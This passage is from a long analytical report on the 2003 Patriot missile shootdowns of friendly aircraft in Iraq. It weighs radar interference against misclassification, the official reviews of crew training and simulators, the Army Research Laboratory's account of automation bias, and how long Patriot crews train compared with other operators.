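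Several sources support the interference explanation. According to Stearns, the Army concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance. The Army command in charge of Patriot in the war reported a "cluttered cyberspace" in which electronic signals disrupted each other, and said this could have contributed to the shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, suggested to MIT Technology Review that Patriot batteries were so close together that one could pick up another's radar signals, generate a false target, and then associate it with a real aircraft nearby.

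Postol's mechanism would make both descriptions partly true. Interference would create the missile track, and the computer would attach it to White's jet. The mechanism would also explain how an aircraft in level flight could look like something falling from space, which a simple labelling error does not. But Postol had no access to the radar data. He also thought something was wrong with the missiles' homing, because they had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft.

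The disagreement matters for training because it affects what a careful crew would have seen. If the radar was following White's jet but had mislabelled it as a missile, the amplification data should have shown an aircraft's speed, and a few seconds of checking would have exposed the mistake. If the track was a phantom, its data might have looked just like a missile's. Alpha's officers apparently found something in the data that made them hold fire. Raytheon, citing the Navy letter, argued that the director's team had failed to recognise that the target was taking evasive action. If that is right, the radar was following the aircraft by the end, since a phantom would not take evasive action.

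Public evidence probably cannot settle this. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night, and the Defense Science Board acknowledged that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. An interaction between interference and classification seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

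### Raytheon's position and the lawsuit

White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon on behalf of his estate and their three children. The family claimed that a malfunction had made the system misidentify White's jet, and that Raytheon knew before the war that such errors were alarmingly frequent.

Raytheon argued that the Army had known for years that Patriot could misidentify aircraft, and had accepted it. *Raytheon Says Army Aware of Patriot Missile's Flaws* (Kerber, 2007) reported a sworn statement by Daniel Kirby, a Raytheon executive who during the war had been an Army officer at Fort Bliss, the centre of Army air defence. Kirby said that the Army knew of documented cases in which Patriot had mistaken friendly vehicles for enemy targets, but deployed it anyway because it considered the system critical. An Army spokesman replied that the statement referred to a report that was already public.

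Raytheon also suggested that the way the Army had used the batteries could have caused the interference. On the day of the shootdown, the Army deployed them in an untried arrangement called "bounding over-watch", in which one unit stands ready to fire while another moves forward. The company also argued that the crew could have prevented the accident by following procedure, and that White might not have switched on his IFF. It cited the Navy letter's charge of an "institutional failure, through training and doctrine" to prepare Patriot for airspace shared with other forces. Raytheon had an interest in finding explanations that did not involve its product, so the number it offered proves little. The charge about training is more useful because a senior naval officer made it within five months of White's death, before any lawsuit.

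No court tested these claims. In September 2008 the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, invoked the state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software and the rules of engagement. The privilege allows the government to withhold evidence that would endanger national security. Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but found that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. He dismissed the suit in December 2008 without deciding whether Patriot had worked properly or whether the crew were to blame.

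### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. According to Hawley, the board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to show that the target was not a missile. The director could have ordered the Patriots to self-destruct at any point before they hit.

Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews, as with the Tornado, had acted as the Army trained them to, and he doubts they knew they had hit an F/A-18. The timing supports him. If the missiles took less than ten seconds to arrive, the director had less than ten seconds to notice an unexpected launch, work out that the track was wrong, and get an abort order to the battery. A few people might have managed it, but it is a harsh standard for a reprimand.

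Raytheon cited the Navy letter as evidence that the director had broken the air commander's instructions by not checking the amplification data before firing. But if the director did not realise that the order would fire the missiles, the director had no reason to think the check was due yet. A stronger criticism of the director's conduct before the launch is that the Army could fairly expect a tactical director to know the batteries' mode. However, the Army had also asked its officers to rely on a precaution that would fail if one of them forgot it.

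Hawley does not say whether anyone issued the reprimand. Central Command's spokeswoman told reporters in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

According to Hawley, after White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. The change cannot have been immediate if Riggs's sources were right that Echo still had authority to shoot the next day. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

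Unlike the standby setting, a requirement for permission does not depend on anyone in the battalion remembering the mode. It also involves someone with a wider view of the sky, which might have saved both the Tornado and White's jet. But asking for permission takes time. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army found that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of Iraqi missile, the FROG-7, and they would have to make their request to an Air Force controller within that time. Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion, and the Iraqis fired no more ballistic missiles that would have tested the arrangement. The Air Force still held the authority to grant permission when Hawley wrote in 2017.

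## What the official reviews said about training and simulators

The harshest official criticism of Patriot training came from a US Army board of inquiry into the two shootdowns, which condemned the way crews had learned their job. The board's reports are secret, and the public knows the criticism only from phrases that Army researchers quoted. The Defense Science Board criticised the training more mildly and published a short summary. People often claim that Patriot's simulators had shown crews an unrealistic picture of the sky, which goes further than what either board said in public.

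### The Army board at second hand

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) of the Army Research Laboratory quote the board as criticising Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". In a rote drill, trainees practise a fixed procedure and pass by doing the right steps in time. The board also wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard", and wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise the job required. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, specify that the board meant training before deployment, which points to what crews had learned at home rather than in Kuwait.

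Two other phrases are harder to attribute. In the 2007 review of human factors in Patriot, Hawley wrote of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The phrase is probably the board's, because he explained that several quoted terms without a citation came from the classified board reports, but he did not say that all of them did. Hawley also quotes a line about Patriot's culture, "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", whose source is also uncertain. It is very close to the British board's criticism of the training and may have come from that inquiry. It is evidence that two inquiries reached the same conclusion only if the Army board wrote it independently.

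The quotations are very likely genuine, because Hawley's team had read the board's reports, the Army published the team's work, and the same words recur across the team's reports. But all the quotations come from this one team, whose members specialized in training and human performance and would naturally have picked out what the board wrote on those subjects. The quotations total only a few dozen words, which is too little to show how the board ranked training against the software or the IFF, or what evidence it had. The team also refers sometimes to one board and sometimes to several, and doesn't say which shootdown each phrase was about.

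In explaining the criticism, Hawley and colleagues write that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, with a list of tasks and a standard for each. This method suits a job whose steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle the next step depends on what has just appeared on the screen, and there may be more than one good way to proceed. A trainee could pass every task on the list and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

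### What the Army said in public

U.S. Army air defence staff wrote within six months of the shootdowns that problems with training and with connections between systems "may have been a contributing factor". Their short information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), drew on three after-action reports, including one by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was in charge of Patriot during the war. The paper did not identify which report each complaint came from.

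One complaint was that units' focus on "Table VIII" limited their ability to carry out their missions. Patriot units train through twelve numbered gunnery tables, and Table VIII is the certification that allows a unit to deploy, according to a later news story on DVIDS, the US military's media service. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares describe, Tables V to VIII are intermediate and Tables IX to XII are advanced. If the tables worked the same way in 2003, a unit could go to war without the advanced training, and its commander had good reason to concentrate on Table VIII. This may be what the Army board meant by a limited standard, though that is an inference.

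The staff also complained that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into Patriot before a battle, or how it affected the fighting. This gap is serious because people make many of the important choices in advance, and a crew who do not understand the settings can hardly tell when to doubt the computer's labels. The staff also wrote that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told one another about the anomalies they were seeing, which supports Riggs's account of false tracks in Jordan that nobody passed on.

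The paper is less useful for judging how much training mattered. The staff coded each of their twelve issues by the kind of remedy it needed, and they gave ten the code for training, including a shortage of long-range communications equipment. A label that broad does little to separate bad training from other problems. The admission that training was a problem still has some value as evidence, because the air defence branch was partly criticising itself.

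By contrast, the 32nd Command's chief of staff wrote in its published history that critics' concerns about Patriot's lethality "should be forever silenced", according to the Arms Control Association. The command did recommend that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries to improve decisions made in a minute or two. That would address inexperience without changing the content of the training.

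The Army's Inspector General also investigated, and Colonel Michael Rhoden briefed the Defense Science Board on that work in October 2003. The board's public summary gives only the briefing's title, so it doesn't show what the inspectors found about training. The Army announced the results of its own investigation in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), which opens with the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot had intercepted.

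### What the Defense Science Board found

The Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, Michael Wynne, commissioned the Science Board's review in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is secret, but the board posted a summary, dated January 2005, on its website that March.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that the IFF had performed very poorly, and the second was that the air defence systems did not share information. The third was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software", which the board thought a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Training was part of this third shortfall. Patriot had run largely automatically, with operators "trained to trust the system's software".

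The board wrote that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, and it did not treat this trust as foolish. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called this a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. The ratio is about 4,600 to 1 if only the nine engaged missiles are counted, and at most about 1,800 to 1 if all the missiles Iraq fired are counted, which the Arms Control Association puts at 23 or more. On any count, friendly sorties far outnumbered the missiles that the crews had trained to stop.

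The Army board thought crews had learned too little for such a dangerous weapon, which would be a fault in any war. The Science Board's criticism was closer to saying that crews had learned the right things for a different war. Preparing for that war was reasonable given the pre-war intelligence, but it was a mistake to prepare crews for nothing else.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, through changes to software, displays and training. Hawley and colleagues reproduce two further extracts from the secret report, which they say are unclassified. In one, the board recommended moving from full automation towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. In the other, it wrote that Patriot's "training and simulations should be upgraded", including the ability to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", meaning events the crew has not been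 told to expect.

The task force finished four months before Hawley's team delivered its assessment to the Army, so it was not repeating the team's conclusions. But it had heard briefings on the Army's investigation of the shootdowns, so the two boards' agreement on training partly reflects shared evidence. Training does not seem to have been the task force's main interest. Only one of the roughly 40 briefings it listed has "training" in its title, and that one was about the move to Patriot's planned successor. Some of the briefings on lessons learned may also have covered training.

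A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the board's report had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. Raytheon had an interest in making that claim. But if the claim is correct, the training looks worse, because a design that sometimes labels friendly aircraft as missiles needs a crew who can catch the mistake.

### What the simulators could show

The board's call for upgraded simulations is the best direct support for the claim that simulators showed unrealistic threats. The board would hardly have asked for the ability to train on confusing scenarios if crews already had it. But the public wording covers only confusion, complexity and surprise, not how many friendly aircraft the scenarios contained or whether the simulated system ever made a mistake.

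The other quotations support the claim only by inference. Operators could have been "trained to trust" the software by what their instructors told them, whatever the simulator showed. "Rote drills" describes how crews practised, and they could have run such drills on a realistic simulator. The 4,000-to-1 ratio describes the war, so it suggests that exercises contained too few friendly aircraft only if no exercise had a similar ratio, which is likely but undocumented.

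The U.S. Army's *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, a manual chapter from about 2000, describes the equipment crews trained on. Patriot's tactical system had built-in training software, so a crew could fight a simulated air battle at their own consoles. Units used it to keep up their skills in detecting, identifying and engaging targets, including under enemy jamming. The Army's air defence school and some overseas sites also had a stand-alone classroom simulator, the Patriot Conduct of Fire Trainer. It had one instructor station and eight student consoles copied from those in the control van and the battalion command post, and it could simulate up to four battalions. It ran the same kind of training software as the real vans, so the two probably shared many limits.

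Since crews practised identification, the scenarios presumably included some friendly aircraft. The Army does not say how many in the manual, or mention false tracks or misclassified aircraft. It is unclear whether the simulated aircraft passed through the same classification software as real ones. Even if they did, the software would be unlikely to misclassify a scripted aircraft that flies a tidy route and answers every IFF challenge.

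A more elaborate kind of simulator, called hardware-in-the-loop, fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, an assessment covering 2005, the Pentagon's test office wrote that evaluating a whole battalion required these simulators, to load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". It recommended fielding one or two more as soon as possible and said they would also be useful for training. So two years after the war, the Pentagon had the technology to simulate a crowded sky but not enough of it, and the wording suggests that training was a secondary use.

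The evidence on false missile symbols is better. Riggs reported that Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce them. Hawley adds that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that this information never reached operator training.

Live exercises may have been more realistic in showing identification failures. The Science Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, had shown up in "many training exercises", so someone had seen friendly aircraft fail to answer in peacetime. The board does not say whether Patriot crews were at their consoles at the time or were told afterwards. Live exercises probably did not reproduce the interference suspected in the F/A-18 case. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

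Crews probably could not use the simulators to practise on false missile symbols or other confusing events, and the evidence for this is good. The evidence about friendly aircraft is weak, since the number that crews saw in a typical exercise is unknown.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the number of friendly aircraft in an exercise matters. The exercise is invented for illustration.

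American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This means 18% of the engagements were fratricides, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable. The percentage is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If they are treated as a random sample, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to about 50%. For a crew looking at a missile symbol, the error rate per engagement is more useful than the rate per friendly sortie, because it reflects how often such a symbol was wrong when somebody fired on it. The rate per sortie sounds excellent, at two errors in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500.

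Suppose a crew trains on a scenario with 20 enemy missiles and 20 friendly aircraft, and the computer mistakes aircraft for missiles at the wartime rate. Each aircraft has a 1 in 20,500 chance of being mistaken for a missile, so a false missile will appear about once in 1,025 runs. A crew that ran the scenario once a week would wait nearly 20 years, on average, to see one.

The two shootdowns are a minimum count of the computer's errors, because they leave out every false symbol that a crew ignored. This is a reason to repeat the calculation with a much higher rate of one error per 1,000 sorties.

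| | One error per 20,500 sorties | One error per 1,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise runs for each false missile | about 1,025 | 50 |
| Chance of seeing one in eight months of weekly runs | about 3% | about 50% |
| Share of missile symbols that are real in the exercise | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| False missiles over 41,000 sorties | 2 | 41 |
| Share of missile symbols that are real in the war | 9 of 11, or 82% | 9 of 50, or 18% |

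Hawley and colleagues estimate that a new officer needed eight months to qualify as a tactical control officer. At the lower error rate, nearly all such officers would start work in the van without ever having seen a false missile, and even at the higher rate, about half would.

The software is equally good in the exercise and in the war, but the mix of objects it has to classify is different. When half of them are missiles, a missile symbol is almost always right. When there are thousands of friendly aircraft for every missile, even rare errors make up a large share of the missile symbols. A crew who learned from the exercise that the symbols are reliable would have been badly wrong to expect the same in Iraq.

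Such practice also discourages doubt. A crew who stop to check a symbol fire later, and at the lower error rate they would make about 20,000 checks before finding an error. If the instructor scores them on speed, they will soon stop checking, which is the right choice within the exercise.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation spreads errors evenly over all flights, but errors cluster where something causes them, such as a descent that resembles a missile's path, a failed IFF or a nearby radar. No battery saw all 41,000 sorties, and one flight might pass several batteries. Some false tracks may have come from interference rather than aircraft. Riggs's estimate of hundreds of false tracks is several times what even the higher rate predicts.

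The example also assumes that the simulator makes errors as often as the real system. If the simulated aircraft always behaved properly, crews would have seen no false missiles, however long they trained. Soldiers also base their trust on what instructors tell them, not only on counting outcomes, and they may change their minds after a few weeks in the field, as the crews who saw false tracks in Kuwait did.

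Realistic numbers alone would be a poor remedy. At the example's lower error rate, a crew would have to watch about 20,500 friendly flights for each false missile, and no training course has time for that. Instructors who want crews to practise on errors have to insert them deliberately, far more often than they occur in real operations, as the Science Board's unbriefed surprises would do.

Hawley and colleagues support the idea but warn that it is easy to do badly. If instructors only copy the anomalies of 2003, crews will learn to recognise those and miss new kinds. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses with the same group, and then "game" it by playing to the events they know are coming instead of thinking.

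However, crews who see false missiles in every exercise may hesitate over a real one. Hawley and colleagues describe the aim as a fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust. The public extracts from the Science Board's report contain no guidance on where that line falls. The board could not easily have calculated it, because the right amount of doubt depends on how many missiles the next enemy fires.

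### How much weight IFF and shared information leave for training

The Science Board listed IFF first among the three shortfalls it identified and described it in the strongest terms, though it did not rank them. Its members were "puzzled" that a deficiency seen so often had never won enough support for a lasting fix. They reasoned that 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units created possibly millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could end in a shootdown. They wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4 and add other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

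The board wrote that Patriot, the AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not routinely exchange data and match their tracks, although people tend to assume they do. The links and software to do this were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", connected mainly to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes only weakly.

In the Tornado case, training was secondary to these two shortfalls, since a working IFF would have prevented the shot whatever the crew had learned. IFF is a weaker explanation in the F/A-18 case. If interference created the track, the battery may have been sending IFF challenges to a point where there was no aircraft to answer. A link to the AWACS would have mattered more than IFF, and training crews to check the track first might have as well.

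Yet the other two shortfalls also make the training harder to excuse. Patriot's software counted a missing reply as evidence of a missile, and the military already knew that Mode 4 often failed. Instructors taught crews to trust that software without teaching them that a missing reply might mean a broken IFF, which made a known equipment fault a reason to fire. New IFF equipment and data links would take years, but instructors could have warned crews about the fault before they deployed.

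A warning would have been more useful if crews had also known which aircraft to expect. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, thought that Patriot operators had too much confidence in the system and could have had more say in the decision to fire without slowing it much. He also told SpaceNews that commanders should tell crews which aircraft are likely to fly over them. If someone had radioed the night's expected return flights to the battery that shot down the Tornado, and its crew had learned that IFF often fails, they would have had a specific reason to suspect that what their screen showed as a missile was a returning aircraft.

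## The Army Research Laboratory's study of how crews came to over-trust

The official boards criticised Patriot training but did not publicly explain how the Army came to train its crews that way. In 2004 an Army Research Laboratory team led by Hawley tried to explain it in a project called Patriot Vigilance. The team's account is the most detailed public one, but it rests on a study of two accidents by a researcher who had expected something like them since 1992.

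### The general's question

The project began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss. Vane asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's director forwarded the email to Hawley with the message "???". Hawley recalls replying that he knew what Vane was talking about, and that he was not surprised by the shootdowns.

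Vane had read the boards' conclusions and was convinced that human performance was part of the problem. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what was on their screens, and an "absolute trust in automation". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley gives the last phrase as "unwarranted trust in automation", so at least one version is a paraphrase. "Unwarranted" fits the evidence better than "absolute", since some crews in Kuwait had begun to doubt their screens.

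Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where, as Hawley puts it, the incidents were "almost inevitable", rather than to have the two nights reconstructed again. The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Hawley does not say how many people the team interviewed, or whether any of them had been on duty during the shootdowns. The training the team watched in 2004 may also have changed a little since the war.

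The team briefed Vane in October 2004 and recommended that the Army rethink how it divided the work between crew and computer, so that soldiers made the firing decisions in practice as well as on paper. It also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise a crew needed.

### From design to automation bias

The team presented its explanation as a chain of causes, which case-study researchers call a logic model. The team meant it to show how the conditions for the shootdowns arose, not what each operator did.

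The chain starts with what the team calls undisciplined automation, in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. During Patriot's design and testing, little effort went into working out what the remaining tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. Most of the remaining work was supervision. In their 2005 report, Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. They add that when a job consists of unrelated leftover tasks, it is hard to form a mental model, an understanding of the system good enough to predict what it will do.

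The second link is the misclassification that operational tests had revealed before the war. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and the developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence. Warnings about it were missing from the units' training, tactics and standing procedures. According to Hawley, everyone assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could.

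Patriot's reputation after the 1991 war made this worse. The units and schools that used the system went along with the developers' lack of urgency about misclassification, and soldiers kept believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. A culture of trusting the system without question developed around that belief.

Training by drill then gave crews confidence in themselves as well as in the machine. Crews who did well in the drills thought they were ready for combat, and their commanders agreed, because the Army's evaluations tested the same drills. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in the control van and the battalion command post, where firing decisions were made. Hawley says that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training, even as successive upgrades made the system harder to understand.

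In the team's view, the chain ended in automation bias, meaning that by the time the war began, crews were likely to monitor the system poorly and accept what it recommended. Hawley notes that Vane had raised these same concerns at the start. That agreement is weak support for the finding, because the team had set out to explain over-trust that its sponsor already believed in. The team's public reports contain no separate test of whether the two crews had trusted the system too much.

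The model fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The Tornado crew accepted a false symbol and fired. By the time of the F/A-18 shootdown, the battalion already knew about false tracks, and according to Hawley's later account, the tactical director did not mean to fire. Forgetting which mode the batteries are in is a different mistake from trusting the computer too readily. The model's earlier links still apply, though, because a more experienced director who understood the system better would have been more likely to know what the order would do.

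### What the team found wrong with the training

In their 2006 report on training, Hawley and colleagues list eight common faults, which they call "Training Demons". One was that instructors checked tasks one at a time and had no standard for the air battle as a whole. According to the 2005 report, this approach neglected the step between learning facts about air defence in a classroom and learning which buttons to press in a simulator. Trainees got much less practice at using the facts to decide what to do, so the training amounted to "If you see X…Then do Y".

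Simulated battles could have filled the gap, but much of the practice in units was free play, in which a crew fought a scenario without close supervision. Free play can easily be mistaken for good training. A crew who hold fire on a friendly aircraft by luck will learn nothing from it unless somebody asks them why. Hawley and colleagues contrast free play with deliberate practice, in which an expert coach watches closely, corrects mistakes at once and has the trainees try again.

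Hawley and Mares also thought that the reviews after each exercise got too little attention. A useful review explains why a decision was right or wrong, rather than just replaying what happened. They attributed much of the success of the Army's National Training Center to thorough reviews, but air defence units did not routinely train there.

Another fault was that courses had a fixed length, so everyone finished on the same day whether or not they had mastered the material. The course for enlisted operators lasted 19 weeks, more than half of which covered maintenance. A graduate could then qualify as a tactical control assistant after as little as four months in a unit.

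The team compared crews' training time with a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to turn a novice into an entry-level expert. A new officer qualified in about eight months, which at 40 hours a week allows at most roughly 1,400 hours of practice. The rule is loose, as other researchers cited by the team put the figure at 10,000 hours, and Hawley and colleagues concede that it depends on what counts as an expert. The comparison suggests that the Army was expecting expert judgement from people who had barely finished learning the job, though it cannot show that a crew with 5,000 hours of practice would not have shot down the Tornado.

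The interviews support this. Experts told the team that Table VIII, the certification a crew needed before deploying, amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares explain that a crew at this level can cope when things are as they appear, but may struggle when they are not. This is some of the project's most useful evidence, because it comes from people who knew Patriot crews rather than from research on other jobs. But the experts were interviewed after the shootdowns, when everybody had a reason to think poorly of the certification.

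### Learning at an automated console

More hours at the same consoles would not necessarily have helped. Hawley and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automated equipment is often a poor place to learn. Beginners on a manual system start with simple jobs and work up to hard ones, but an automated system does the simple jobs itself. Beginners therefore mostly watch, and the first task they have to do themselves may be difficult even for an expert.

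The study also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who says that automation filters the information people see. Experts lose some of the cues they rely on, while beginners may never learn which cues matter and get used to waiting for the computer's answer. A Patriot trainee who sees hundreds of missile symbols but seldom looks at the speed and height data behind them becomes good at recognising symbols. In the F/A-18 shootdown, that data was one tab away, but to use it in a few seconds, a crew would have needed to be in the habit of checking it and to have a good idea of a real missile's speed and height.

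The team asked whether operators should learn on less automated equipment first, but left the question to further research. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot's built-in training software was not suited to developing expertise, particularly in the middle stages of training. Crews who arrived at a more advanced training facility often needed remedial lessons before they could use it.

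The team warned against simply copying the anomalies of 2003 into training scenarios, for several reasons. If crews practise an abnormal event often enough, it becomes routine and they treat it as one more rule. Instructors also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Hawley and Mares add a warning from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that trainees may come to think the few surprises they have practised are typical of everything they will meet. Such a crew might go to war more confident than before and still be unprepared for a new kind of error.

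### Trust that varies with the situation

The team recommended that crews develop situation-specific trust, an idea from earlier research, rather than simply trust the system less. Operators would rely on the computer where it works well and check it where it is known to be weak. Hawley and colleagues say that to do this, operators must learn how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which circumstances make those errors more likely. Developers would have to be "brutally honest" about reliability and test the system hard enough to find where it fails.

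In the Tornado case, a crew with such training could have trusted the system completely against ballistic missiles and still double-checked an anti-radiation missile symbol that appeared, with no IFF reply, on the approach to a friendly air base.

The F/A-18 is a harder case because the false track looked convincing. If radar interference caused the track, the warning sign was the number of Patriot radars nearby, and nobody had taught crews to treat that as a reason for doubt. Situation-specific trust can only protect against failures whose causes someone has already identified and taught to crews.

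Hawley and colleagues wrote that even well-prepared operators might not be able to make the judgements that this kind of trust requires, and they called for much more research.

To prepare crews for failures that nobody had foreseen, the team wanted the Army to train them in two stages to develop what it called adaptive expertise. Crews would first practise ordinary air battles, without tricks, until they were reliably good at them. They would then face increasingly strange scenarios under an expert coach, preferably keeping the same crewmates. The order matters because people can't notice that something is odd until they know what is normal. Hawley and Mares explain that experts under time pressure seldom compare options one by one. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and do what worked then, so they need a large stock of past cases.

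Some of those cases should be failures. The 2006 report criticises the Army's habit of training people in small steps that keep them from making mistakes, because people learn quickly from mistakes. It is much better for a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft in a simulator, and then find out why, than to do it for the first time in a war.

Hawley and colleagues expected the Army to find this difficult. They repeated two other researchers' judgement that most crews can become adaptive but most will not. Crews need time, good coaches and the motivation to study the system in depth, and the Army tended to move people on before they became proficient. The team pointed to the Army's helicopter pilots as a better model. Many are warrant officers, who specialise in flying throughout their careers, whereas commissioned officers go on to staff jobs and commands.

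Hawley later became more pessimistic. In 2017 he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a system like Patriot, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. If he is right, better training would prevent some mistakes but never make the crew a dependable safeguard.

### The warning of 1992

Hawley had been working on automation in air defence at Fort Bliss in 1992, soon after the Gulf War. He concluded from research on automation in other fields and his own experience with Patriot that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on the automatic mode. He warned system developers and training developers, but by his account the warnings had no effect. He then made the argument in an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation". The project ended late that year and he moved on to other work.

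After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists, who told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

The warning makes hindsight a weaker objection to the study, because Hawley had identified much of this chain eleven years earlier and so did not invent it to fit the shootdowns. The specialist's reaction is also some evidence that the paper was more than a vague complaint about computers.

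But outsiders cannot check how specific the prediction was. The team's 2005 report has the same title but is a different text, since it cites a good deal of research from after 1992. If the paper mainly warned that crews would trust the automatic mode too much, almost any mistaken launch would have seemed to confirm it. Hawley also had a stake in the answer because of the warning, and if the accidents did not surprise him, he may not have looked very hard for other explanations.

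To his credit, Hawley also criticized his own profession. He reviewed about twenty years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that none had discussed the operators' weakening control or their inadequate training. His colleagues, he wrote, had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room". When tests did reveal problems with human performance, people often dismissed them as training issues to be fixed later, and mostly never fixed them.

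### How far two accidents can support the model

The larger weakness is that the team had nothing to compare the shootdowns with. It studied two engagements that went wrong and found the same background to both: heavy automation, unreported errors, a trusting culture, drills and inexperienced crews. Every American battery in Iraq shared most of that background, so it may explain why a shootdown was likely somewhere, but not why these batteries fired and others did not. Alpha Battery, for example, held fire, though it was in the same battalion as the battery that hit the F/A-18.

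The study also cannot show how much each link mattered, because all the links were present in both shootdowns. It has no case in which crews had good training but a badly designed job, or poor training but a well-designed job. Hawley's phrase "almost inevitable" is too strong for this kind of evidence.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon settled Patriot's design early and got feedback from users only when the work was nearly complete, too late to change much. Ding relies partly on a 2022 interview with Hawley, and attributes to him the view that this process was the biggest obstacle to safer performance in Iraq. The two accounts are compatible, since the team's chain of causes also starts with design, but they are not independent. They also have different practical implications, because if Ding is right,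 the main effect of better training would have been to compensate for faults that earlier advice from soldiers could have prevented.

Ding also writes that serving officers usually run boards of inquiry, such as those whose documents the team used, and tend to avoid questions about system design that might implicate senior procurement officials. A board could therefore overstate the role of training. This criticism applies less to the team, because it put design first.

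Hawley also warned against laying "too much blame" on the crews or the staff supporting them, although Vane's complaint could easily be read as saying that the operators had been careless. He traced their failings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army had moved from manual control to supervision one upgrade at a time, without anyone choosing the final arrangement as a whole and without changing the training to match.

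The team published no comparison of crews who fired on a false missile symbol with crews who saw one and held fire, which would have been a stronger test. It compared the Army's training times with those of Israeli Patriot crews and American air traffic controllers, who both trained for much longer, but it did not compare how often the groups made mistakes.

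## Comparisons with other crews who supervise automated systems

If poor training explains the 2003 shootdowns, crews who train longer or are taught to be more sceptical should make fewer such mistakes. Israeli Patriot crews, air traffic controllers and US Navy Aegis crews offer partial tests of this idea. The Navy's record is the most informative, and it supports the idea less than one might expect.

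### How long it takes to qualify

In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues compared American Patriot crews with Israeli ones and with civilian controllers who direct aircraft between US airports. The American Patriot figures are estimates from experts the team consulted and assume the shortest possible on-the-job training.

| | Formal courses | Training on the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | about 4 months | 4 months | about 8 months |
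| US Patriot control assistant | nearly 5 months | 4 months | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | 15 months | at least 16 months | at least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

American Patriot officers and air traffic controllers spent about the same time on formal courses. Nearly all the difference in their training was in how long they then worked as apprentices before being trusted to work alone.

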